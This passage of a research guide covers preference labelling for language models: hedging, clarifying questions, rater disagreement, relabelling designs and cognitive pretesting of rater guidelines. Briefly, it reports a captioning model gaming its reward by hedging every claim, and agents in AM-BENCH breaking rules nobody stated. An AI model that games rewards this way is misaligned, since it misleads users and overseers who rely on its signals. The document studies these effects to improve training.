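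Existing data may allow a comparison of hedging under different guidelines. In its 2022 examples, Anthropic told raters that admitting ignorance of a flight price was better than inventing one, while other projects gave no such advice. Zhou and colleagues pooled Anthropic's labels with three other data sets when they counted hedges. Counting hedges separately in each data set would show whether they did better under Anthropic's guideline. The result would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the prompts, raters and models also differed and many of Anthropic's raters may never have opened the examples.

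Some guidelines do specify how to score hedging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that scores honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident answer that is entirely wrong gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. This rules out the reversal that Fein and colleagues found in wrong answers. But raters can apply the scale only if they can check facts well enough to know which answers are wrong.

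### Clarifying questions and the turn that raters never see

A hedged answer already contains everything the user will get, while the benefit of a clarifying question comes after the user has replied and the model has answered again. A rater who compares "Six weeks" with "Which country, and is it a renewal?" sees a complete answer next to an incomplete exchange. Even a rater who knows that the guideline favours useful questions has to imagine the rest of the conversation.

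Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this way of collecting labels teaches models to guess what users mean. Their remedy was to judge a question by the answer it leads to. For each ambiguous request, they simulated several users who meant different things, and produced labels in four steps:

1. The model writes some direct answers and some clarifying questions.
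2. Each simulated user replies to each question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. A response scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and a direct answer wins any tie.

Suppose four people, each from a different country, ask how long it takes to get a passport. "Six weeks" is right for one of them, so it scores 25%. If the model asks for the country and then gives the right figure to three of the four, the question scores 75% and wins. If it asks whether the passport is for a holiday, the replies don't help, and the final answer is still right for only one person. That question also scores 25%, and the direct answer wins because it takes less of the user's time.

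The researchers trained three small language models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, about 60% of which were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers it found.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
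| Always asks, trained on an ordinary reward model's choices | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model could not reliably distinguish useful clarifying questions from useless ones, even though it was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. Its choices helped one language model a little and made almost no difference to the other two. Labels based on outcomes beat it by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

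In that comparison, the reward model ranked clarifying questions only against each other, so the gain doesn't show how often ordinary labels favour a direct answer when a clarifying question would have been better. The simulated users were also ideal. They always replied, never got annoyed and knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that contained that answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. This may be why asking for clarification improved scores even when the original question was unambiguous.

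Deciding when to ask a clarifying question proved harder than asking a good one. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising questions it could answer correctly without help.

The experiment used no human raters, and it changed what the labels measured rather than how a guideline described the task. Still, it suggests that wording has limits, because raters told to reward questions that would lead to a better answer can't see that answer when they choose. Anthropic's early raters continued each conversation with the response they had chosen, but they had to choose before seeing what a question would lead to.

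Older evidence suggests that preference training makes models worse at asking clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave language models the openings of real conversations in teaching, persuasion and emotional support, and compared the models' next messages with what a person had written. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see", which help people understand each other. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 never did.

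To find the cause, the researchers trained Mistral, a small open model, and measured it repeatedly during training. Training on examples of good responses made no clear difference. As preference training went on, the timing of the model's clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements matched human timing less and less.

This evidence that preference training reduces clarifying questions is weaker than it looks. Mistral asked for clarification in 0.5% of its messages before preference training and 0.9% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error, but it became worse at identifying when people would ask. In other models, which were trained on human preference data, the three behaviours combined became less frequent, by an average of 7% or 12% depending on the training method.

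Shaikh and colleagues found a possible source in Mistral's preference data, where 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Their search counted every question, including polite offers of more help. A language model produced these preferences, so human raters' reading of a guideline cannot have caused the pattern directly. An AI rater judging one response at a time has the same difficulty as a person, because it doesn't see the user's reply either.

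### What current models do when information is missing

Current models still tend to answer incomplete questions as if they were complete. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that attempted to answer an underspecified question were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of their 471 answers stated an assumption, such as "Assuming you are renewing a British passport, ...", or mentioned that something was missing. The models generally either asked for clarification or picked a meaning without saying so.

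Hedges gave users little help in spotting the bad guesses. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but 75.3% of wrong answers across all the questions in the study contained no hedge. Models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was underspecified as when it was complete.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, face a more expensive version of the problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the rules. In one example, a request for an exact count of the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. They ran five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools. Over 20,160 runs, each kind of gap did a different kind of damage:

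- When the goal was unclear, agents completed 57 percentage points fewer tasks, partly because some stopped to ask and the experiment gave them no reply.
- When background information was unclear, they used the most computation, without succeeding more often.
- When the rules were unclear, they finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the intended rules fell by 73 points.

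The researchers estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete information, many unfinished tasks would have succeeded, but most of the rule violations would still have happened. An agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it, much like the survey respondents who never thought to check whether a lamp was furniture.

How often agents asked clarifying questions depended more on the harness, the software surrounding the model, than on the model itself. The same trained model asked more in one harness than in another, so preference labels can't explain that difference. A developer whose agent rarely asks questions has reason to check the harness as well as the rater guideline.

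Benchmarks also encourage models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests behind popular leaderboards and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A company that selects models by such tests would encourage confident guesses even if its raters had judged every hedge correctly.

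### When the penalty is right

Some hedged responses should lose preference comparisons. A hedge helps when it separates doubtful statements from reliable ones, but not when it appears everywhere or in the wrong places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner whose statements were sometimes incorrect. When the researchers added hedges to all the incorrect statements and no others, people accepted 34% of the incorrect statements instead of 59%. Their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed.

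The results were worse when the system placed the hedges itself. It added 42 hedges, 13 of them on correct statements, and missed other errors. People accepted the missed errors slightly more often than before (62%, up from 56%). They may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that a statement was safe, as the trivia players did with plain statements. A guideline that rewarded every hedge would therefore encourage models to produce misleading signals.

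Models can also hedge to avoid criticism. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system for training models to write image captions, in which a judge compares the claims in different captions. A model could avoid losing points by making every claim uncertain, so the system limits the number of uncertain phrases based on the caption's length. It multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9, for each phrase over the limit, so five phrases over the limit cut the reward by 39%.

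Correcting a bias can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, trained on data that others had curated to remove a preference for long answers, penalised length so strongly that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The researchers' own correction for hedging also raised the scores of hedged answers in general. A developer who adds labels that favour hedging should also include pairs in which the direct answer is better.

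The same applies to clarifying questions. If the user had asked, "How long does it take to renew a British passport?", the response "Which country, and is it a renewal?" should lose every comparison, because the user has already given both answers. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. It also began to ask for clarification, but its timing matched the human supporters' no better than chance.

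## How to tell whether the guideline caused the disagreement

Raters who disagree about a clarifying question may have understood the guideline differently. They may also have different tastes or no real preference, or one of them may have skimmed the response. Rewriting the guideline does nothing about skimming, so a developer should look for the cause before changing the text. Someone who holds a labelled data set can do this in five steps:

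1. Repeat some pairs, to find labels that are merely unstable.
2. Compare the labels with the guideline authors' own, because raters can be consistent, and even unanimous, and still have misread the guideline.
3. Estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the pairs, from the raters, and from particular raters on particular kinds of pair.
4. Sort the contested pairs by how the responses differ and by what the guideline says about them.
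5. Have raters label the same pairs again with a definition added.

Steps 3 and 4 need no new labels, but they need each rater's individual choices, which public data sets often leave out. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes how scarce such data are. In MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, two crowd workers and two experts judged every pair, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, was released with averaged scores and no rater identities. PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, has only one rater per conversation, so nobody can compare two people's judgements of the same response.

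### Repeating pairs to find unstable labels

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types by what produced them. The examples in the table are scores out of 100 from PRISM, where the same person sometimes rated the same response more than once.

| Type | What lies behind the label | One rater's scores for one response | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
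| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or didn't read properly | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Agreement with a user's political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

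The first two types come from older research on opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when he asked them the same political question at different times. Psychologists later found that people may choose one option but give a higher score to the one they rejected, which suggests that they form a preference in response to how the question is asked.

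Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. These numbers don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They assigned the types by reading the prompts and responses, and classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference anyone might have about them. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

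They also tested whether wording changes judgements, using PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It contained only seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher decided that three of these pairs had the same meaning. When the same person rated both prompts in one of those three pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. A developer can test a guideline's wording by asking half the raters "Is this response helpful?" and the other half "Does this response assist the user effectively?"

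PluriHarms also found that the majority's harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts when the researchers filtered out the less consistent raters. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

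Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts about self-harm will also give widely varying scores within that theme, so filtering by this measure may have removed discerning raters along with erratic ones. Some labels would also flip after any change of raters. In simulated panels of five, drawing only on the more consistent half of raters changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only on the less consistent half changed it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

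For routine work, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, separated by at least 20 other items and preferably in another session. At $0.50 per label, 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 labels. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch only severe problems. A rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily match on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 repeats.

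Raters can contradict their own earlier choices fairly often even when nothing is wrong with the guideline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose the response they would rather receive, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

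This figure is a rough baseline for disagreement between raters. If labels change only at random, two raters who read the guideline the same way and have the same preferences will disagree as often as one rater who labels the same pairs twice, which here is about 32% of pairs. Only disagreement above that level needs another explanation.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people rating how similar two responses were disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores. Individual raters gave stable scores when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Different raters agreed fairly well about similarity of form (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), but much less about similarity overall (0.37) or similarity of meaning (0.33). Carelessness can't easily explain this, since careless raters would also contradict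 themselves. The raters probably had steady but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant, though some may have been stricter than others.

Records of how people read can also help rule out skimming as a cause of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters as they moved through prompts and responses. It found more disagreement where raters took long, looping paths through the text, but not where they had read less of a response. Such paths may reveal hesitation, but they may not reveal a wrong interpretation that a rater is sure of.

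### Consistent raters can share a misreading

Showing raters the same pairs again can't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "decisive". This rater has a real, stable preference for something the guideline's writers did not ask for.

Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance, which means that the same question measures different constructs in different people or groups. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They state that consistency checks cannot detect this. In their scheme, labels from the decisive rater would count as genuine preferences and go into the training data.

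One tool they recommend is the analysis of differential item functioning, which psychologists use to find test questions that work differently in different groups. The analyst compares groups that generally answer alike and looks for particular items on which they diverge. Suppose two teams of raters make nearly the same choices on ordinary pairs, but when one response is a clarifying question, one team picks it 20% of the time and the other picks it 60% of the time. The developer would know that clarifying questions divide the teams, but the cause could be a difference in training, in how they read the guideline or in taste.

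Comparing groups won't reveal a misreading that everyone shares. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree and succeeded, but the resulting labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

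To find a shared misreading, a developer needs labels from people who know what the guideline is supposed to mean. Several of the guideline's authors should independently label a sample of pairs before they see what the raters chose. If the authors disagree with one another, they have not settled on what the guideline should measure, so the raters had no definite standard to apply. If the authors agree among themselves but not with the raters, the developer should then check whether the written text supports the authors' interpretation.

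*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates rater error from ambiguity in a set of interview questions for researchers who have run labelling projects. A label is an error if it contradicts the stated guideline, and ambiguous if the guideline allowed more than one correct answer. If the raters' choice of "Six weeks" contradicts a rule they had been given, the developer should ask why they missed it. If the only instruction was "Choose the more helpful response", the guideline writers were relying on a rule they had not written down.

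### Separating the pairs, the raters and their readings

Reading pairs one at a time is slow, and statistics can show where to look. Chew and colleagues adapted a method from psychological testing that divides labelling errors into sources. In the basic version, the tendency of rater i to label item j correctly on occasion t is

Y* = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here μ is the item's true value, β its difficulty, ρ the rater's stable tendencies and σ a temporary lapse, such as a moment of tiredness. A function like the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model turns Y* into a probability. For tasks where people may reasonably differ, Chew and colleagues replace the single true value μ(j) with μ(j) + δ(i, j), where δ is the lasting difference between how rater i and people in general interpret item j.

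A misread guideline could affect several of these terms:

| Source | Example with the passport question | Could the guideline be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty (β) | Every rater hesitates between "Six weeks" and the hedged answer | Yes, if it is silent about this kind of pair |
| Rater's tendency (ρ) | One rater departs from the others on pairs of every kind | Yes, if the misread word matters in every pair, but poor skills or carelessness would look the same |
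| Passing lapse (σ) | A tired rater clicks on the wrong response | Hardly |
| Rater's interpretation of the item (δ) | One rater rejects clarifying questions but otherwise chooses as the others do | Yes, and this is the clearest sign |

The table doesn't include a misreading that all raters share, because that changes μ itself. Chew and colleagues had to estimate the true label from the raters' consensus, and their main model counts any label that differs from that consensus as an error. If most raters misread "helpful", the few who understood it as intended will look unreliable.

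The researchers tried the method on 500 items from a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled each item and explained their choices. Two months later, in a blinded review, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense.

When the consensus label was treated as correct, error rates varied more between items than between raters. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items and 0.30 between raters. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but this is partly true by definition, since an item counted as ambiguous if the raters had accepted more than one label for it.

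Chew and colleagues then counted a label as an error only if the rater later rejected their own explanation. The differences between items fell almost to zero (0.05), and those between raters grew to 1.19. Raters were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones, as one would expect if they held firm but different interpretations.

In a third analysis, some raters regularly accepted some colleagues' reasoning more than others', even after the model adjusted for how strict each rater was. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove a difference in outlook, because two raters may also agree if they use the same shortcut or learned from the same guideline and examples.

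The study had only four raters and one task, so its results show that the method can work but not what to expect from preference data. The evidence on momentary lapses is especially weak because nobody labelled an item twice. Instead, the researchers treated two ways of scoring the same label as if they were two occasions.

A developer can apply the idea to clarifying questions with a simpler model. Let x(j) be 1 if only the first response in pair j asks a question, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Then fit

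log-odds that rater i picks the first response = d(j) + s(i)·x(j)

The term d(j) is how strongly raters in general favour the first response, and s(i) is how much more this rater favours questions than the average rater does. On an evenly matched pair, a rater with an s of 1.5 picks the question 82% of the time, and one with an s of −1.5 picks it 18% of the time. If the values of s fall into two clusters, the raters probably follow two different rules about questions. With only 25 evenly matched pairs from one rater, the standard error of s is about 0.4, so small differences between raters could easily be due to chance.

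### What the contested pairs have in common

Numbers like these show who disagrees and on what kind of pair, but someone still has to work out how the responses differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the individual labels from both. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out those where everyone had only a slight preference or none. The researchers read samples of these pairs and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

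| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
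| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than from mistakes. Their table is better evidence that the disagreements aren't mistakes than that they come from preferences. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied (a kappa of about 0.6). The category "length" also describes how two responses differ, not why a rater chose one. One rater may have chosen the shorter answer because they dislike long ones, and another the longer answer because they thought "helpful" meant "thorough". Both choices would fall under "length", although only the second depends on how the rater interpreted the guideline.

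The first row, on unclear prompts, is also easy to misunderstand, because disagreement over such prompts can be partly the guideline's fault. A guideline can't make the user's request clearer, but it can specify whether raters should reward a guess, an answer that covers several possibilities or a clarifying question. The passport question is one example of an unclear prompt. Another is a request to "pretend" to be a database server, which one response treated as an invitation to describe itself and the other as the start of a role play.

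An AI rater used to settle contested pairs would bring in a preference of its own. On unclear prompts, an AI rater gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI rater declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and in 73% of those where they agreed, so its verdicts did not show which pairs were contested.

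If a data set has only one label per pair, no disagreement is visible. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, which a developer could use to guess where raters would split. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, the best of these models ranked the contested one as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did no better than chance. The best model's accuracy is enough to choose pairs for a second look, but not to label them as contested.

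The developer can also sort pairs by how the guideline applies to them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) provides the scheme that Razeghi describes, which sorts pairs by whether the principles in a list agree on the better response, conflict, or favour neither response.

They applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety data set. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, human labels went against them 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data, and overall preference labels did so 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

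The raters had never been given the principles by which Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. The researchers took them from a project that had collected rules for chatbots from members of the public. A language model, GPT-4o, decided which response each principle favoured, and a "consensus" could consist of one principle if the other 20 favoured neither response. When asked for an overall preference, GPT-4o almost never contradicted this consensus, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Some of the human disagreement with the consensus may therefore reflect quirks in GPT-4o's judgement. In PKU-SafeRLHF, labels for helpfulness alone went against the consensus more often (20.0%) than labels for safety (14.0%). This is unsurprising, because many of the principles concern harm, which raters judging only helpfulness were not assessing.

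The scheme is more useful to a developer who replaces the borrowed principles with the rules in the raters' own guideline. People should check a sample of the judgements about which response each rule favours, particularly if an AI rater makes them. The results then suggest what to look for:

| What the guideline's rules say about the pair | If raters agree with one another | If raters disagree |
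|---|---|---|
| They favour one response | Did the raters choose it? If not, they may share a misreading, or the rule may be a bad one | Some raters misread, missed or ignored a rule |
| They conflict | Raters share a priority that the guideline may not state | The guideline may need an order of priority |
| None applies | Raters share a taste or an assumption | The guideline is silent, and raters fill the gap differently |

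### Relabelling the same pairs with a definition

Sorting produces guesses about the cause of disagreement. Kraus and Kroll advise developers to examine the disagreements in a pilot study and ask whether clarifying the task would resolve them or whether they depend on personal judgement. Developers can test this directly by clarifying the task and collecting the labels again, as survey researchers did when they repeated interviews with explanations added.

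The experiment needs a control group, because labels change when people label the same items a second time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) labelled the same data several times, using both people and language models as raters. They asked for either scores of single responses or choices between two. Very few items were ambiguous under all conditions. Overall agreement stayed about the same across conditions, but the labels of individual items changed. A developer who compares only the overall kappa before and after a guideline revision could therefore miss its effect.

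A reasonable design randomly divides the original raters into two groups. After a delay, both groups judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. One group uses the old guideline plus a definition, and the other uses the old guideline plus irrelevant text of similar length, since any new instruction may make people more attentive. The pairs should include some on which everyone agreed the first time.

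Suppose 80 raters first compare pairs of responses under the instruction "Choose the more helpful response". The developer then adds this definition for half of them: "A response is more helpful if it is more likely to lead this user to the right result. If the answer depends on something the user has not said, asking for it counts as helping." The invented figures below are the share of raters who choose the first response in each pair.

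| Request and responses | First time (80 raters) | Again, old guideline (40) | Again, with definition (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport: "Six weeks." or "Which country, and is it a renewal?" | 60% | 58% | 5% |
| A toast for a sister's wedding: a funny one or a sentimental one | 51% | 53% | 48% |
| "How much should I tip?": "10%." or "Which country are you in?" | 91% | 90% | 18% |

With 40 raters in each group, a gap of up to about 22 percentage points between the last two columns could be chance. The gap on the passport pair is 53 points. Only the group that saw the definition almost stopped disagreeing, so the old guideline had left open a question that a sentence could settle.

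The raters still disagree on the wedding toast. They can't have overlooked the definition, because the same people changed their choices on the passport pair. The definition doesn't help here because either toast could be the right result. If the repeated labels show that most raters in the control group stuck with their own first choice, their tastes are stable, and the developer must decide whether to favour one style, keep the split or leave such pairs out. If many of them switched, they had no firm preference, and a longer definition would only give them a rule for a choice the developer may not care about.

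Disagreement can also persist because raters can't tell which response is correct. In that case, the developer should repeat the test, giving raters the relevant facts instead of a definition.

The tipping pair is the most worrying of the three, although nine out of ten raters chose "10%" from the start and repeating the pair under the old guideline confirmed their choice. Only the definition shows that they were applying a different standard from the one the guideline's authors intended. A developer who relabels only contested pairs will miss such cases.

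Few projects can afford 80 raters per pair. A developer can instead pool several dozen pairs of the same kind, such as pairs in which one response asks a question, and have a few raters from each group judge each pair. The developer must then calculate the margin of error from the number of raters as well as the number of labels, because one rater's misreading affects every pair that rater judges.

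Passing this test doesn't prove that the definition is good. A rule that the longer response always wins would also end most disagreements, much as the categories of television violence did. The new labels should therefore match those that the people who wrote the guideline gave independently, including on pairs they didn't have in mind when they wrote the definition.

The test also can't show why 58% of the raters chose "Six weeks" under the old guideline. They may have taken "helpful" to mean "quick to use", or they may have understood it as intended and disliked being asked questions. The definition would change their labels in both cases. The difference matters if the labels are supposed to show what people prefer, because the definition would have corrected a misreading in the first case and suppressed a real preference in the second. Someone has to ask the raters how they understood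 the question to find out which explanation is right.

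## How to pretest a rater guideline

Cognitive pretesting, also called cognitive interviewing, means interviewing a few people as they answer a survey question to find out how they understand it. Survey organisations usually do this before a survey begins, while the wording can still change. The method suits rater guidelines because labels don't show what raters took the words to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues name it as one way to detect raters who each consistently apply a different reading of the guideline.

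Some labelling projects already do something similar. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that several testers label the same items without conferring. Managers then ask the testers whose labels conflict how they interpreted the guideline. But testers who share a misreading may never disagree, as with the invented tipping pair, so managers should also ask about some pairs on which everyone agreed.

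### What happens in an interview

In *Cognitive Interviewing*, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe the usual procedure. One participant answers a draft question, then explains how they reached the answer. The interviewer asks follow-up questions about the draft question, called probes, and records the conversation. An interview should last about an hour and never more than 90 minutes. Answering takes two to three times as long as it would in the real survey, so a rater who normally spends three minutes on a pair could get through about six pairs.

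The two main techniques are think-aloud interviews and probing. In a think-aloud interview, participants say whatever passes through their minds as they work. They often practise first by counting the windows in their home aloud. This technique can reveal problems that nobody expected, but many people find it tiring or unnatural. In probing, the interviewer asks about particular words or decisions. This is easier for participants and can expose misreadings they haven't noticed, but too much probing can create problems that weren't there before. Most interviewers combine the two. For preference labels, it is sensible to have raters think aloud on one ordinary pair, then judge the important pairs in silence and answer probes afterwards, because talking while reading two responses may change their choice.

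The interviewer can ask probes concurrently, right after each answer, or retrospectively, at the end of a section or the interview. Raters remember their reasoning better when probed concurrently, but a rater who has just defined "helpful" for an interviewer may apply that definition more strictly to the next pair. Asking the probes right after a short block of two or three choices avoids most of the forgetting and most of the influence on later choices.

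Cibelli Hibben and de Jong also advise interviewers not to ask participants to critique the questionnaire. People rarely notice what is wrong with a question, so most people will answer yes to "Is this instruction clear?" Asking why someone holds an opinion is also unreliable, because people have limited access to the reasons for their attitudes. "What does this word mean to you here?" is a better probe than either.

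### Which raters to interview

Participants should come from the pool of people who will do the labelling rather than the developer's own staff, who already know what the guideline is supposed to mean. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend choosing people for variety rather than to match the population exactly. For a guideline, that means including newcomers, raters with months of practice and people who have worked under another company's definition of "helpful".

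Participants' first language also matters. *Pretesting* (Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues, 2016) reports that Spanish and Chinese speakers in one study tended to repeat questions word for word when asked to paraphrase them. Someone who does this may still understand the question, so the interviewer should try another probe, such as asking for an example. If the guideline is translated, some participants should not know the original language, because bilingual raters may use it to fill gaps in the translation.

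Interviewing only the most talkative raters may miss some misreadings of the guideline. More educated people tend to give more useful accounts of their thinking, but they may not misread the same things as everyone else. Participants also think harder in an interview than they would at work, so interviews are a poor guide to how many raters will skip the definitions.

The developer should fix the obvious faults in the draft before asking anyone to test it. Eckman (2025) advises writing labelling instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, so that a 13-year-old could follow them.

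### How many interviews

The usual guidance is 5 to 15 interviews per round, with at least two rounds so the second can test changes made after the first. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, measured how much such small samples miss. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged the wording of each. Ten interviewers, who did not know the flaws were deliberate, then conducted nine interviews each. The 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the 90 to see how many of those problems a smaller study would have found.

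| Interviews | Average share of the 210 problems found |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | about a third |
| 15 | 45% |
| 20 | about half |
| 50 | about 80% |

Small samples found serious problems more reliably, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious problems had less than a 50% chance of being found. "Serious" is a rough category because it rests on the ratings of three experts whose scores correlated at only 0.23. A rater guideline typically asks one question repeatedly, so it probably has fewer problems to find than a questionnaire with 60 flawed questions, and the percentages in the table do not predict what share of a guideline's problems a pretest would find.

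Blair and Conrad's formula is easier to transfer. Suppose a share p of raters hold a particular reading, and an interview with one of them reveals it with probability c. The chance that n interviews reveal the reading at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ

Here cp is the chance that any one interview reveals the reading, and (1 − cp)ⁿ is the chance that all n of them miss it. Solving for n gives the number of interviews needed:

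n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − cp)

The next table applies this to a 90% chance of discovery. It uses Blair and Conrad's values of c, which are 0.9 for very good interviewing and 0.4 for barely adequate interviewing.

| Share of raters with the reading | Interviews needed, very good interviewing | Interviews needed, barely adequate interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 13 |
| 20% | 12 | 28 |
| 10% | 24 | 56 |
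| 5% | 50 | 114 |

Better interviewing can cut the number of interviews needed by more than half. The formula assumes that participants are a random sample and that the interviews are independent. If one interviewer has a favourite theory about what raters misunderstand, the developer will learn less than from the same number of independent interviews.

For a preference guideline, these numbers are fairly encouraging. In the earlier passport examples, a second reading reversed the order of two responses only when more than about a third of raters held it. Ten interviews would reveal a reading that common with a probability of 76% to 97%, depending on how well the interviewers detect it. Rarer readings can still distort the results on close pairs. If ten interviews reveal no misreading, as many as 26% of raters could still have one (the upper limit at 95% confidence), even if the interviewers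 miss nothing.

Ten interviews per round are therefore a reasonable start. Caspar and colleagues prefer several small rounds to one large pretest. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), which gives advice on marking errors in computer-written text, also says that a guideline will probably need several pilot studies.

### What to test

The test should use the real labelling screen, with its buttons and scale, because human feedback partly reflects the interface, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude.

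Testing a definition requires a case that it doesn't mention, so a developer can show raters a new request and ask what the definition requires. Survey researchers do the same with vignettes, which are short stories about an invented person. In one example, they asked participants where a census form should list Maria, a live-in housekeeper who spends weekends with her husband and children. Only 36% said she should be listed with her employers, as the form's instructions required.

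A card sort also shows what a rater thinks "helpful" covers. The interviewer writes one behaviour on each card, such as "gives a range", "asks which country" or "adds a link", and the rater sorts the cards by whether the behaviour makes a response more helpful, makes it less helpful or makes no difference.

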